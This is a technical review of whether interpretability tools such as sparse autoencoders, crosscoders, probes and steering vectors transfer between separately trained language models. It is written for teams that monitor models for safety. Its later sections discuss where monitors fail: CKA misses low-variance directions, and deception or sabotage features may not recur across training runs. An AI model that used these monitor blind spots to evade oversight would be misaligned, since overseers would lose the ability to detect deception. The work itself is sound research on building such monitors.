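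This is a reason to be careful about treating stability across SAE seeds as evidence of stability across training runs. Two transcoders trained on one model can both find its neurons, because the neurons are the same each time. A new training run has new neurons, and if Gemma resembles GPT-2, only a few percent of them will have close counterparts in the first model. A feature could therefore recur in every transcoder for one model and still be missing from a model from another run. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test this or study SAEs trained on the residual stream, where the link to neurons may be weaker.

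### Crosscoders

Comparing features between two models is harder because their coordinates differ. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that an SAE from one run fails on another run's activations until those activations are rotated. Matching features from separately trained SAEs by when they are active doesn't depend on the coordinates, but *SharedSAE* (2026) notes that earlier attempts paired only a minority of features. *SharedSAE* instead trains one dictionary jointly on several models.

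A crosscoder takes the same approach. As *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains, it combines the activations of all the models into one shared set of features, then uses a separate decoder to reconstruct each model's activations. For models A and B,

> z = σ(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b)
>
> ĥ_A = D_A z + c_A and ĥ_B = D_B z + c_B

Each feature has a direction in both models, and these directions needn't be related. Training also pushes a feature's decoder vector towards zero in any model that doesn't use it. Researchers can then compare the lengths of the feature's two vectors, d_A and d_B:

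> relative norm = ‖d_B‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A relative norm near 0.5 suggests that the models share a feature, and one near 0 or 1 suggests that only one model has it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses relative norms to track features across the checkpoints of a single training run. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies crosscoders to models from different families, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

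*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) seems to come closest to comparing two training runs. It compares a dense model with an independently trained mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Nearly 19,000 features had relative norms between 0.3 and 0.7, which suggests that the models share them. However, the paper concludes that the usual method of training crosscoders overestimates how much is shared when the two models' activations are very different.

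Part of its evidence is that many supposedly shared features had dissimilar, and sometimes opposite, directions in the two models. This is weak evidence, because even a truly shared feature needn't point the same way in both. A better check would be to give the crosscoder one model's activations at a time and see whether the feature is active on the same tokens for both models.

*ChronoLens* (2026) warns that crosscoders can also make the opposite error, because decoder norms can make a shared feature look specific to one condition. As a control, it uses a second crosscoder trained on data with no systematic difference between conditions, and accepts the first crosscoder's results only if the first finds at least twice as many condition-specific features as the second. Any crosscoder study of two training runs would need a similar control.

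### Attention superposition

Heads might have the same problem as neurons. "Attention superposition" is the idea that a model spreads one function over several heads, each of which also contributes to other functions. If models do this, a single head would be the wrong unit to study even within one model, and we would have little reason to expect it to recur in another.

*Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results Anthropic published in 2025, gives some evidence for this. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained "multitoken transcoders" on an 18-layer model. These learn features that move information between tokens, and each feature can use its own weighted mixture of a layer's attention patterns. When the researchers limited each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The features also looked harder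 to interpret, and more of them linked seemingly unrelated tokens.

They treated this as moderate evidence, which seems about right. A restricted model will generally fit worse than a flexible one, so some loss was likely even without superposition, though a factor of two to four is large. In a related experiment, one SAE trained on two layers' value vectors together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs, which suggests that attention features can also span layers.

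A year later, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, still suspected in *HeadVis* that some features are spread across heads, but they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They require each head to be hard to interpret alone and to make sense only together with others. The run in which He and colleagues found five heads carrying one answer isn't enough to meet this standard, because each of the five might be easy to interpret alone.

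Luger and colleagues found an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that clearly has several jobs. It attends from the end of a year to its first digit, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from one line break to the previous one. These jobs don't need to interfere with each other. Unlike a neuron, which can write in only one direction, a head can write in many, so later layers can distinguish its jobs.

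This could lower head stability even if every job recurs across runs. Suppose one head handles both years and line breaks in one run, while in another run these jobs are split between two heads that each also do something else. Neither head would match the original well, although the second model does everything the first does. It's unclear how much of the dip in stability in the middle layers this explains, because the clearest example is in an early layer, where stability tends to be high.

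A monitor that tracks this head's attention would respond to years, long words and line breaks alike. Monitoring the residual stream, where the heads' outputs are added together, avoids some of these problems.

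## The residual stream compared across training runs

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable across training runs than the attention heads that write to it, in all the architectures and with both optimisers they tested. They are probably right, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because it scores heads and streams in different ways and has no baseline for the stream. If the finding holds, a monitoring team is more likely to find something familiar in a retrained model's stream than in its individual heads.

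### The test

They gave 100 prompts to two runs of the same configuration and recorded the stream in each layer after the heads had added their outputs and before the MLP added its own. They then used CKA to compare each layer's stream in one run with the same layer's stream in the other.

Switching from Adam to AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models but had no major effect on the residual stream. Bali and colleagues suggest that the training objective and the shared stream may push separate runs towards the same total even where their heads differ. The lack of a major effect on the stream fits this explanation, but it would also fit a CKA score that is already near its maximum or too insensitive to detect changes in the heads.

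They used the kernel version of CKA, following Kornblith and colleagues' code with "threshold" set to 1.0. This setting makes the kernel as wide as the median distance between inputs, so two inputs at that distance get a similarity of exp(−1/2), or about 0.61. A kernel this wide avoids the inflated scores that very narrow kernels produce.

The number of inputs is a bigger concern. If each prompt contributes one vector, there are only 100 inputs for a stream 512 numbers wide. Pure noise of that size would score about 0.90 with this kernel, slightly more than with linear CKA. Real activations should have a lower baseline, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ties the baseline to a stream's effective dimension rather than its width. The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions that share most of the variance. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, a common measure is

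> effective dimension = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Putting this in place of the width in the earlier formula for noise gives the linear CKA of two unrelated streams with the same effective dimension:

| Effective dimension | 100 inputs | 4,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 512 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The right-hand column is more accurate if every token in the 100 prompts counts as an input, although tokens from the same prompt aren't independent. Shuffling one model's prompts would show whether the baseline is negligible or very high.

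### Two scores on different scales

The head and stream scores are not directly comparable, even though both are cosines between two tables and run from 0 to 1. Chance agreement between attention patterns raises a head's score, and so does choosing the best match. The stream's score comes from centred tables, and each layer has only one candidate to match.

The two scores also measure different things. An attention pattern shows where a head takes information from, whereas the stream is the information itself. The comparison therefore moves both from a part to the total and from the source of the information to its content.

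Correcting for the baselines could reverse the ranking. The middle-layer head in the earlier example had a raw score of 0.70 and a corrected score of 0.54. If a stream scored 0.95 and unrelated streams scored 0.90, its raw score would be higher than the head's, but its corrected score would be only 0.50. These numbers are invented, but the published comparison doesn't rule out a similar reversal.

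A fairer test would apply the same measure, CKA, to each head's output, to the summed output of all the heads in a layer, and to the stream. If single heads scored 0.4 and their sum scored 0.8, summing the heads would explain most of the stream's stability. If the sum also scored 0.4, the stability would have to come from somewhere else.

### How a sum can be stable when its parts are not

Suppose a layer has two heads, each of which writes a vector of two numbers:

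| | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Run B | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.8) | (1, 1) |

Neither head in run B writes the same vector as a head in run A, but the later layers receive (1, 1) in both runs. Infinitely many pairs of head outputs have this sum, because adding any vector δ to one output and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged.

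Training has little reason to prefer one split over another. The loss L depends on the outputs h₁ and h₂ only through the stream x to which they are added, so

> ∂L/∂h₁ = ∂L/∂h₂ = ∂L/∂x

Both heads get the same error signal, which specifies how the total should change but not which head should change it. But the heads aren't fully interchangeable, because each can only write information from the tokens it attends to.

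Adding heads together doesn't by itself guarantee a stable total. Suppose eight heads write vectors of equal length, and each head's output differs between runs by half that length, in a random direction. If all eight write in the same direction, the differences partly cancel and the sum changes by only about 18%. If they write at right angles to one another, the sum changes by 50%, the same as a single head. The total is then stable only if the heads' differences offset one another, as they do in the table.

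Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, come closest to testing whether a layer's combined attention output recurs across runs. They trained small transformers from 30 random seeds on an artificial grammar that resembles Python code. For all 435 pairs of runs, they computed linear CKA on each layer's combined attention output and, separately, on its MLP output.

| | Attention output | MLP output |
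|---|---|---|
| Two-layer models | 0.25–0.26 | 0.54 |
| Four-layer models | 0.25 | 0.47 |

So in these models, the sum of a layer's heads wasn't very similar across runs. Small-sample inflation is unlikely to matter much, since Schulz and colleagues used every token position in the evaluation set and the models' streams are at most 32 numbers wide. But such tiny models may not behave like GPT-2, and the researchers didn't score the stream itself or single heads, which might have scored even lower.

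The stream could still look stable because it carries forward everything from earlier layers. Suppose the stream entering layer 5 is the same in both runs and has a variance of 10 in each of its main directions. The heads of layer 5 then add vectors that are unrelated between the runs, with a variance of 1 in each of an equal number of directions. Linear CKA falls from 1 to only 0.99 if those directions are new to the stream, or to 0.83 if the stream already uses them. The stream in a middle layer can therefore get a high score even if everything the middle-layer heads write differs between runs. Such a score would mislead a team that wants to monitor something those heads compute.

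### What the models share before they learn anything

Two untrained models can also have similar residual streams, because they receive the same tokens. Each model starts with a random vector for every token in its vocabulary. In a wide stream, two random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of two inputs is large if they are the same token and close to zero otherwise. CKA compares the two models' tables of these dot products, which are almost the same. The embedding remains part of the sum in every later layer, so it can keep the CKA score high there too.

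Comparing two untrained copies of the same architecture would show how much of the score comes from this. Another useful control would be to compare the streams only where a single word, such as "bank", appears in many different contexts. The token's own embedding would then be constant and couldn't contribute to the score.

Residual streams from two runs could have a high CKA even before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA between pairs of models was 0.612 after training but 0.864 when all the weights were random. Some of the higher figure could be small-sample inflation, because models of this size have residual streams more than 800 numbers wide. But a measure of whether two models agree on each problem's five nearest neighbours, for which chance is below 1%, was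 also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). These models differ in architecture and data as well as in their seeds, so the numbers don't carry over to repeated runs, but they do show that a high CKA needn't be the result of learning.

Better evidence that separate runs learn similar geometry comes from a study of how people learn languages. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer GPT-style models on a small artificial language. Some learned to predict the next token, and others to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. For each model, they made a table of how differently it represented the two inputs in each pair, then correlated these tables between models.

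| Comparison | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs that predict the next token | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ten runs that judge grammaticality | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| A prediction model and a grammaticality model | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The architecture and the language are the same in all three rows. If these alone made the models similar, the last row would also be high. It is close to zero, so most of the agreement between runs seems to come from what the models were trained to do. This is the control that the comparison of heads and streams most needs, but it has two limitations. The two kinds of model saw partly different training sentences, and results from two-layer models trained on an artificial language may not carry over to a model like GPT-2.

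### Information that probes can find in every run

Van der Wal and colleagues probed the PolyPythias models, which were trained on ordinary text, for seven linguistic properties. They found a similar amount of information about these properties in every run, and it changed in a similar way during training. The amount began to rise at about step 1,000 and was mostly stable after step 10,000, except in the smallest models.

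They also measured how efficiently a probe could extract the information, by comparing the code length for the labels with the length needed for an untrained model. Models above 100 million parameters scored 5–10 percentage points higher than smaller ones on tasks that depend on meaning, such as named entities and sentiment. On grammar tasks, efficiency was similar at all sizes.

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the models' representations remain similar across seeds. Their probes support a narrower claim, that similar information is available in each run. Every probe learns its own weights and its own mixture of layers:

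> h(x) = Σₗ αₗ hₗ(x)

Here hₗ(x) is the stream at layer l, and training sets the weights αₗ. One run might hold information about sentiment mainly in layer 3 and another mainly in layer 5, yet the two probes could be equally accurate. The study also measured angles between probes, but only for successive checkpoints of the same run, where the angles settled at about 20°.

This narrower claim is still useful for monitoring, because a team can train a new probe after each training run. But all seven properties are common in ordinary text, so these results are weak evidence about rare properties.

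Some other comparisons across seeds are less relevant than they sound. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports a correlation above 0.99 between seeds, but the correlation is between patterns of CKA, each computed between the layers of a single model. Two runs with completely unrelated streams could still both have similar neighbouring layers and dissimilar distant ones.

### How far the models' predictions agree

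Another check is to compare the runs' predictions. Rotating the stream doesn't change them, so two runs that predict differently must differ in more than their coordinates.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this for five PolyPythias runs at each size, on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two models assign the same probability to every possible next token s:

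> KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

The agreement between runs went through four phases:

| Training steps | Agreement between runs | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Barely changes | Give every token roughly the same probability |
| 16–256 | Rises sharply | Learn how common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | Falls sharply | Start to use the context |
| After 2,000 | Slowly rises in larger models | Get better at using earlier text, as induction heads form |

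The models' predictions improved throughout, so in the third phase the runs became more accurate even as they became less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions. Cohen's kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to its final level of about 0.5 by step 10,000.

Runs of larger models became similar again faster in the last phase. Runs of the smallest models never did, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. The 410M result may understate how well stable runs agree, because its five runs include seed 3, one of the two seeds with sudden jumps in training loss. Seed 3 is in four of the ten possible pairs.

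Agreement also depended on the kind of token. Runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They disagreed more on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start. An average over ordinary text, including an average similarity between streams, mostly reflects the common tokens, so it can hide these differences.

### Similar streams and different answers

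Two models can have highly similar residual streams and still process a problem differently. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

Similarity also predicted behaviour poorly. Pairs of models that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Models were more alike on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics showed the opposite pattern, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are fewer ways to solve a mathematics problem correctly, so the successful models have to work alike.

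The paper concludes that the models share a way of encoding their inputs but not a way of reasoning. The claim about encoding is well supported, but the claim about reasoning is mostly an inference from the drop in CKA, since the paper doesn't trace how any model reached its answer. The later layers prepare the next-token prediction, so models with different vocabularies may differ there even if they reason alike. Two training runs of one architecture have the same vocabulary, so the drop between them could be much smaller.

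Repeated runs can differ more in their later layers too, at least in image models. *TextTeacher* (2026) trained a small vision transformer from three random seeds and found the runs similar in early layers but substantially different in deeper ones. Adding a text-based training objective made the deeper layers more alike across runs. A single stability score for the whole stream would hide this difference between layers.

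Usama and Chang also tested whether the information models share affects their answers. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right 66% of the time on another model. Removing the directions the probes used changed only 1.5% of answers on problems that all the models had solved, and 5.5% on a larger set that most of the models had solved. Usama and Chang describe the shared information as present but largely unused.

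This is a fair warning to anyone who relies on probes, but the experiment is limited. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the probes had found little shared information to remove. Only five problems were solved by every model. As with single heads, other parts of a model may compensate for what an ablation removes.

### Small directions that CKA can miss

A high CKA doesn't rule out differences in small directions, which may be the ones that matter most for safety. To see how little such a difference affects the score, suppose two streams match exactly except in direction j, where the activations are unrelated but have the same variance. Then

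> CKA = 1 − λⱼ² / Σ λᵢ²

If all 512 directions have equal variance, losing one of them lowers CKA from 1 to 0.998. If direction j has a hundredth of the variance of the largest direction, losing it lowers CKA by at most 0.0001, but a probe that reads direction j would drop from perfect accuracy to chance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) confirms that CKA depends on the square of a direction's variance, with a proof and tests on five sets of brain recordings.

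*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) shows how large the blind spot can be. It describes a test on image models that removes directions from a model's activations and checks when a similarity measure registers a bigger change than retraining with a new random seed would cause. CKA did so only after about 99% of the directions were gone, so by CKA a model that has lost nearly all its small directions still looks closer to the original than a second training run does.

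A direction with little variance can still have a large effect, because a later layer can multiply it by large weights. It may also have little variance only because it represents a rare property. A direction that is active in one document out of 10,000 contributes almost nothing to an average over 100 varied prompts.

Some direct evidence suggests that the overall geometry matches across runs while the details differ. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a sparse autoencoder trained on one Pythia-70m run explained 85–99% of the variance in another run's stream after a rotation aligned their coordinates. But individual features were much less consistent, and their activity in the two runs correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average, depending on the position in the network. Good reconstruction is also a weak test, because in a smaller model from the same study, a sparse autoencoder explained 94–98%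 of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations.

Yang and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their models with brain scans of 102 people learning the same artificial language. The grammaticality models had slightly more consistent geometry across seeds than the prediction models, yet the maps of where they matched brain activity correlated at only 0.11 to 0.13 between seeds, compared with about 0.86 for the prediction models. This is mathematically unsurprising, because if two runs' tables correlate at 0.77 and the first correlates at 0.10 with some third quantity, the second could correlate with that quantity at anything from −0.56 to 0.71. The overall similarity of two streams is therefore very weak evidence that they share a property only weakly related to their main structure.

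None of these studies tested a direction for deception or sabotage across seeds, so whether such directions recur is an open question. There are reasons to expect them to be less consistent than directions for grammar or sentiment. Deception and sabotage seldom help to predict ordinary text, so training puts little pressure on separate runs to represent them in the same way. The runs' predictions also differ most on rare tokens, and sparse autoencoders recover rare features least consistently, even within a single model.

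## Why a direction found in one model does not carry over directly to another

A probe or steering vector is a list of numbers in one model's coordinates. The same numbers will usually give an unrelated direction in a model from another training run, even if that model has learned the same property. Transferring them requires a map between the two residual streams, which must be applied differently to probes and steering vectors.

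### The transfer rules

Suppose the activations of models A and B on the same text satisfy

> h_B = M h_A

where M is an invertible matrix. Adding a steering vector v to A's stream gives h_A + v. The corresponding state of B is M(h_A + v) = h_B + Mv, so the steering vector for B is Mv.

A probe with weights w reads w·h_A. Since h_A = M⁻¹h_B, the same reading in terms of B's activations is

> w·h_A = wᵀM⁻¹h_B = (M⁻ᵀw)·h_B

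The probe for B is therefore M⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of M times w.

If M is a rotation, its inverse equals its transpose, so M⁻ᵀ = M and the two rules are the same. For example, a 90-degree rotation takes the activation (3, 1) in model A to (−1, 3) in model B. A probe on the first coordinate, w = (1, 0), gives 3 in model A. The same probe gives −1 in model B, but rotating it to (0, 1) gives 3 again.

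With other maps, the rules give different results even for a probe and a steering vector that start out identical. Suppose M multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, so that the activation (3, 1) in model A becomes (30, 1) in model B. As a probe, the direction (1, 1) gives a reading of 4 in A, and the correct probe for B, (0.1, 1), gives the same reading. As a steering vector, (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), which is about 79 degrees from that probe. Using (10, 1) as a probe in B would give a reading of 301, nearly all of it from the first coordinate.

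A constant offset between the models, h_B = M h_A + b, makes little difference. It cancels out of the steering rule, and it shifts every probe reading by the same amount, so the team only has to reset the probe's threshold. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs both rules, because its encoder reads from the stream like a set of probes and its decoder writes to it like a set of steering vectors:

> new encoder = W_enc M⁻¹, new decoder = M W_dec

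Real models never match exactly, and M has no inverse if one stream is wider than the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues therefore fit two maps, one in each direction, in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). To transfer a steering vector v from A to B, they apply the map from A to B, which gives M_AB v. To transfer a probe w, they apply the transpose of the map from B to A, which gives (M_BA)ᵀw. This is equivalent to mapping B's activations into A's coordinates and applying the original probe there.

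### One dictionary and nine runs

The most direct test on separate training runs comes from *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by the independent researcher Jordan McCann. It uses the nine extra Pythia-70m seeds that van der Wal and colleagues released. McCann trained an SAE on one run's residual stream, applied it to the other runs, and scored the result by

> explained variance = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

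where ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0. A reconstruction that varies as much as the real activations but has nothing to do with them scores −1.

McCann measured seven points in the residual stream. Without alignment, the average score ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11, and it was negative at every point from the end of the third layer on. A Procrustes rotation raised it to 0.85–0.99. A two-layer toy model trained to check brackets showed the same pattern, whether or not its runs shared input and output weights.

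McCann also argues that the rotation R between two runs looks completely random. Its distance from the identity matrix I satisfies

> ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where d is the width of the stream and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation that sum is close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2 × 512) = 32.00. The measured average was 31.99. The eigenvalues of R also had the spread that a random rotation would give.

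A simple reordering of the coordinates can pass both of these tests. Any reordering that moves every coordinate is exactly the same distance from the identity matrix I, and one that moves all 512 coordinates round in a single cycle also has almost perfectly spread eigenvalues. A more informative check is how close R is to a reordering, and the closest one was only about 7% closer to R than I was. This agrees with de Varda and colleagues' finding that individual coordinates recur only slightly between models.

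If the rotation is random, a direction and its rotated counterpart typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√512, or 0.04. A probe copied without rotation would then measure something almost unrelated to its target.

### Why a good reconstruction is weak evidence

The negative scores are good evidence that the runs use different coordinates. The high scores after rotation are much weaker evidence that the runs share features, because the score measures only how well the SAE reconstructs the second run's rotated activations. It doesn't depend on what the first run computed for the same tokens. Any rotation that moves the second run's activations into a region the SAE reconstructs well will score highly, even if it matches unrelated features.

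Rotated activations from other runs scored 0.976 to 0.990 in the toy model, where matching random noise scored 0.94 to 0.98. In *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), a blog post on the same work, McCann shows how badly unrotated transfer fails by noting that it scores below noise. But the noise score also weakens the evidence from rotated transfer. Noise contains no features, so at most the last few percentage points can be evidence of shared ones. McCann gives no noise score for Pythia, where it would matter more.

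McCann fitted the rotation to centred activations. If the rotated activations were also shifted to the first run's average, some of the improvement came from that shift rather than from the rotation.

A useful control would align the two runs' largest directions of variation in order of size, without using information about which tokens correspond. If the SAE still explained 90% of the variance after this alignment, the high scores would show only that the two residual streams have similar overall shapes. A more direct measure is how well one run's activations predict the other's on new text, but the paper doesn't report it.

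McCann ran one test that depends on matching tokens, applying the same SAE to both runs and correlating each feature's activity token by token. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%.

The rotation recovers some real correspondence between the runs, since random matches wouldn't produce that rise in correlation. But a correlation of 0.44 means that a feature's activity in one run accounts for only 19% of the variance in its activity in the other. The paper concludes that rotation explains most of the difference between runs, which may be true of the stream as a whole but isn't true of a typical feature. Either the runs differ in their finer details, or a rotation fitted mainly to the large directions misaligns the small ones. Both problems would make a monitor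 that relies on a single feature less reliable when transferred to another run.

### Decoders that match too well

Another result from the same experiment does not fit the rotation account. McCann trained a separate SAE on each run and compared their decoder directions without applying any rotation. At the intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine of the best matches was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann interprets this to mean that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

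That can't be right if the decoder directions come from the models. The steering rule implies that a feature with direction d in one run should have direction Rd in the other. If R is random, d and Rd are unrelated, and the best match among 4,096 candidates (eight per dimension, as in McCann's smaller SAEs) would have a cosine of only about 0.16 by chance.

A more likely explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same random decoder and stayed close to it, though the paper doesn't report how they were seeded. The Pythia SAEs were trained on only 65,536 distinct tokens, which is little data to move a decoder far from its starting point. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on as many as 4 billion. An SAE can also reconstruct well with a decoder that has hardly moved, because thousands of random directions are more than enough to span a 512-dimensional space and the encoder can learn how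 to combine them.

Studies of SAEs trained on a single model make a natural match of 0.9 look even less plausible. These SAEs share the same coordinates, yet Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with different seeds shared well under half their features by a stricter test. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) examines SAEs trained on three sizes of Pythia and on a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic. Reconstruction converged within tens of passes through the data, but the decoders from different SAE seeds were then no more alike than random dictionaries. In the arithmetic model, the average best match kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73.

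This should be easy to check with McCann's released code, either by retraining the SAEs from different random initialisations or by measuring how far each decoder direction moved during training. If the unrotated cosines fell to about 0.16 after retraining, the rotation account would be stronger, because its most puzzling result would have been an artefact.

### Steering vectors that nobody rotated

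McCann built three steering vectors on one Pythia run, contrasting positive with negative sentiment, one name with another, and large with small numbers. Each vector was built from 20 sentences per class. McCann then added each one, without rotating it, to the fourth layer's residual stream in other runs and measured how much the predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The change was 1.8 to 10 times larger than in the run the vector came from.

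KL divergence is never negative, so it measures how much the predictions changed but not in which direction. It therefore can't show that the vector steers the other way, as the blog post says, or justify the paper's term "inverted" transfer. A random rotation would make the copied vector nearly perpendicular to the correct one, not opposite to it. The copied vector would then have little of the intended effect and would disrupt the model in some arbitrary way, which fits the large changes.

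In the toy model, one vector did transfer cleanly between runs without rotation. It shifted the model's count of open brackets. The five runs in that test shared the output weights that read this count, so the direction was the same in each run. Ordinary training runs don't share these weights, so a monitoring team can't rely on a vector transferring without rotation.

*Features of SAEs are universal* recommends rotating the vectors before trying them again, but it lists the resulting improvement as a prediction, and neither the post nor the paper reports the experiment. The paper describes the prediction as qualitatively confirmed because unrotated vectors fail. Their failure shows that the vectors have to be changed somehow, but it doesn't show that rotating them is enough.

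### Joining two models together

Model stitching tests a map between two models' residual streams by its effect on behaviour. A researcher runs the first layers of model A, converts the residual stream with the fitted map, and runs the remaining layers of model B on the result. If B's layers can use the converted stream, the combined model predicts well.

*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) traces stitching to Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the lower layers of one image network to the upper layers of another. Bansal and colleagues later stitched networks that differed only in their random seed. Csiszárik and colleagues joined networks with a single linear map with an offset, and found that similarity scores don't necessarily predict how well the stitched network performs.

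Chen and colleagues applied this to pairs of language models of different sizes from the same family. They trained the two maps together so that each predicted one model's activations from the other's and reversed the other map. The maps connected layers near the middle of the models or about three quarters of the way through. The figures below are losses on held-out web text, where lower is better.

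| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The paper describes this as close to the original performance. That is fair for the model that starts in GPT-2 small and finishes in GPT-2 medium, which does about as well as GPT-2 small alone. In the Pythia and Gemma pairs, though, both combined models predict worse than the smaller original. An increase in loss from 3.14 to 3.99 multiplies perplexity by about 2.3. A linear map clearly carries a lot of usable information between these models, but it also loses a lot.

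SAEs also explained much less variance after transfer. In the Pythia pair, the figure fell from 83% for the original SAE in the smaller model to 48% for the transferred version in the larger one. This test is stricter than McCann's because the reconstruction has to match the larger model's actual activations after passing through both maps. It is also partly unfair, because an SAE built for a 512-dimensional stream can't cover all 768 dimensions of the larger one. When used as a starting point for further training, the transferred SAE reached a high level of explained variance with 30–50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch, so even an imperfect transfer could reduce the work of rebuilding a team's tools.

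Single directions did better, at least on some tasks. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70m for eight two-way classification tasks and applied them to Pythia-160m through the map. On average, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Probes that used only a few SAE features also transferred on most tasks, but did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages until the researchers retrained them on the same features.

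The steering tests covered only the Gemma pair and used vectors meant to make the model answer in one of 20 European languages without being asked. Results varied widely by language. A German vector from the 9B model made the 2B model answer in German 79% of the time, against 81% for the 2B model's own vector. For Hungarian, the figures were 6% and 72%. Going from 2B to 9B, the transferred French vector worked 69% of the time, against 9% for the 9B model's own, so a model's own vector isn't always a good upper limit on how well a transferred one can work.

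### Probes survive the move better than steering vectors

Chen and colleagues tested probes and steering on different pairs of models, so their results can't show which transfers better. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested both on the same three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted maps on unlabeled neutral text and moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair.

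A probe's score is the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher reading than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the margin over 0.5 that the target model's own probes achieved. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, when both were set to strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. In 11 of 12 cases, the steering vector kept a smaller share than the matching probe.

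Part of this gap comes from the scales. The target's own probes scored 0.96–0.98, so close to the maximum that even a much weaker probe would keep most of the score. On a scale without this ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65–79% and beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases. Those 12 cases come from only three models, so they are far from independent. But the same gap appeared for a third concept, whether the model can answer a factual question, where the probes kept 89–96% and the steering vectors kept 30–79%.

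The experiment also shows that the two transfer rules matter in practice. These are the scores for probes moved into Gemma, as a share of the above-chance score of Gemma's own probe:

| Probe | Probe rule | Steering rule | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, from Llama | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Truthfulness, from Qwen | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment, from Llama | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment, from Qwen | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

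A good probe moved by the wrong rule does barely better than guessing, or slightly worse. Gemma's residual stream seems to vary a great deal along directions that carry neither concept, and the steering rule gives those directions a lot of weight, as happened with the vector (10, 1) in the earlier example. A rotation, which can't stretch anything, worked about as well as the probe rule in 10 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker didn't use a rotation to move steering vectors, so that test is missing here too.

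Even within one model, a good probe can be a poor steering vector. The usual steering vector is the mean difference Δμ, the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. The best probes also allowed for how much the activations vary within each class:

> w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ is the covariance within the classes, and a larger λ means a weaker correction for it. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of Δμ. Gemma's own Δμ barely worked as a probe for truthfulness, scoring about 0.60, but could still change the model's answers.

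Comparing only the angles between directions can also lead a team to reject vectors that work. Sadeghi and Becker moved two sentiment vectors into Gemma. The vectors' cosines with Gemma's own Δμ were −0.17 and −0.02, yet they kept about 70% of its steering effect. Most of Gemma's Δμ apparently lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

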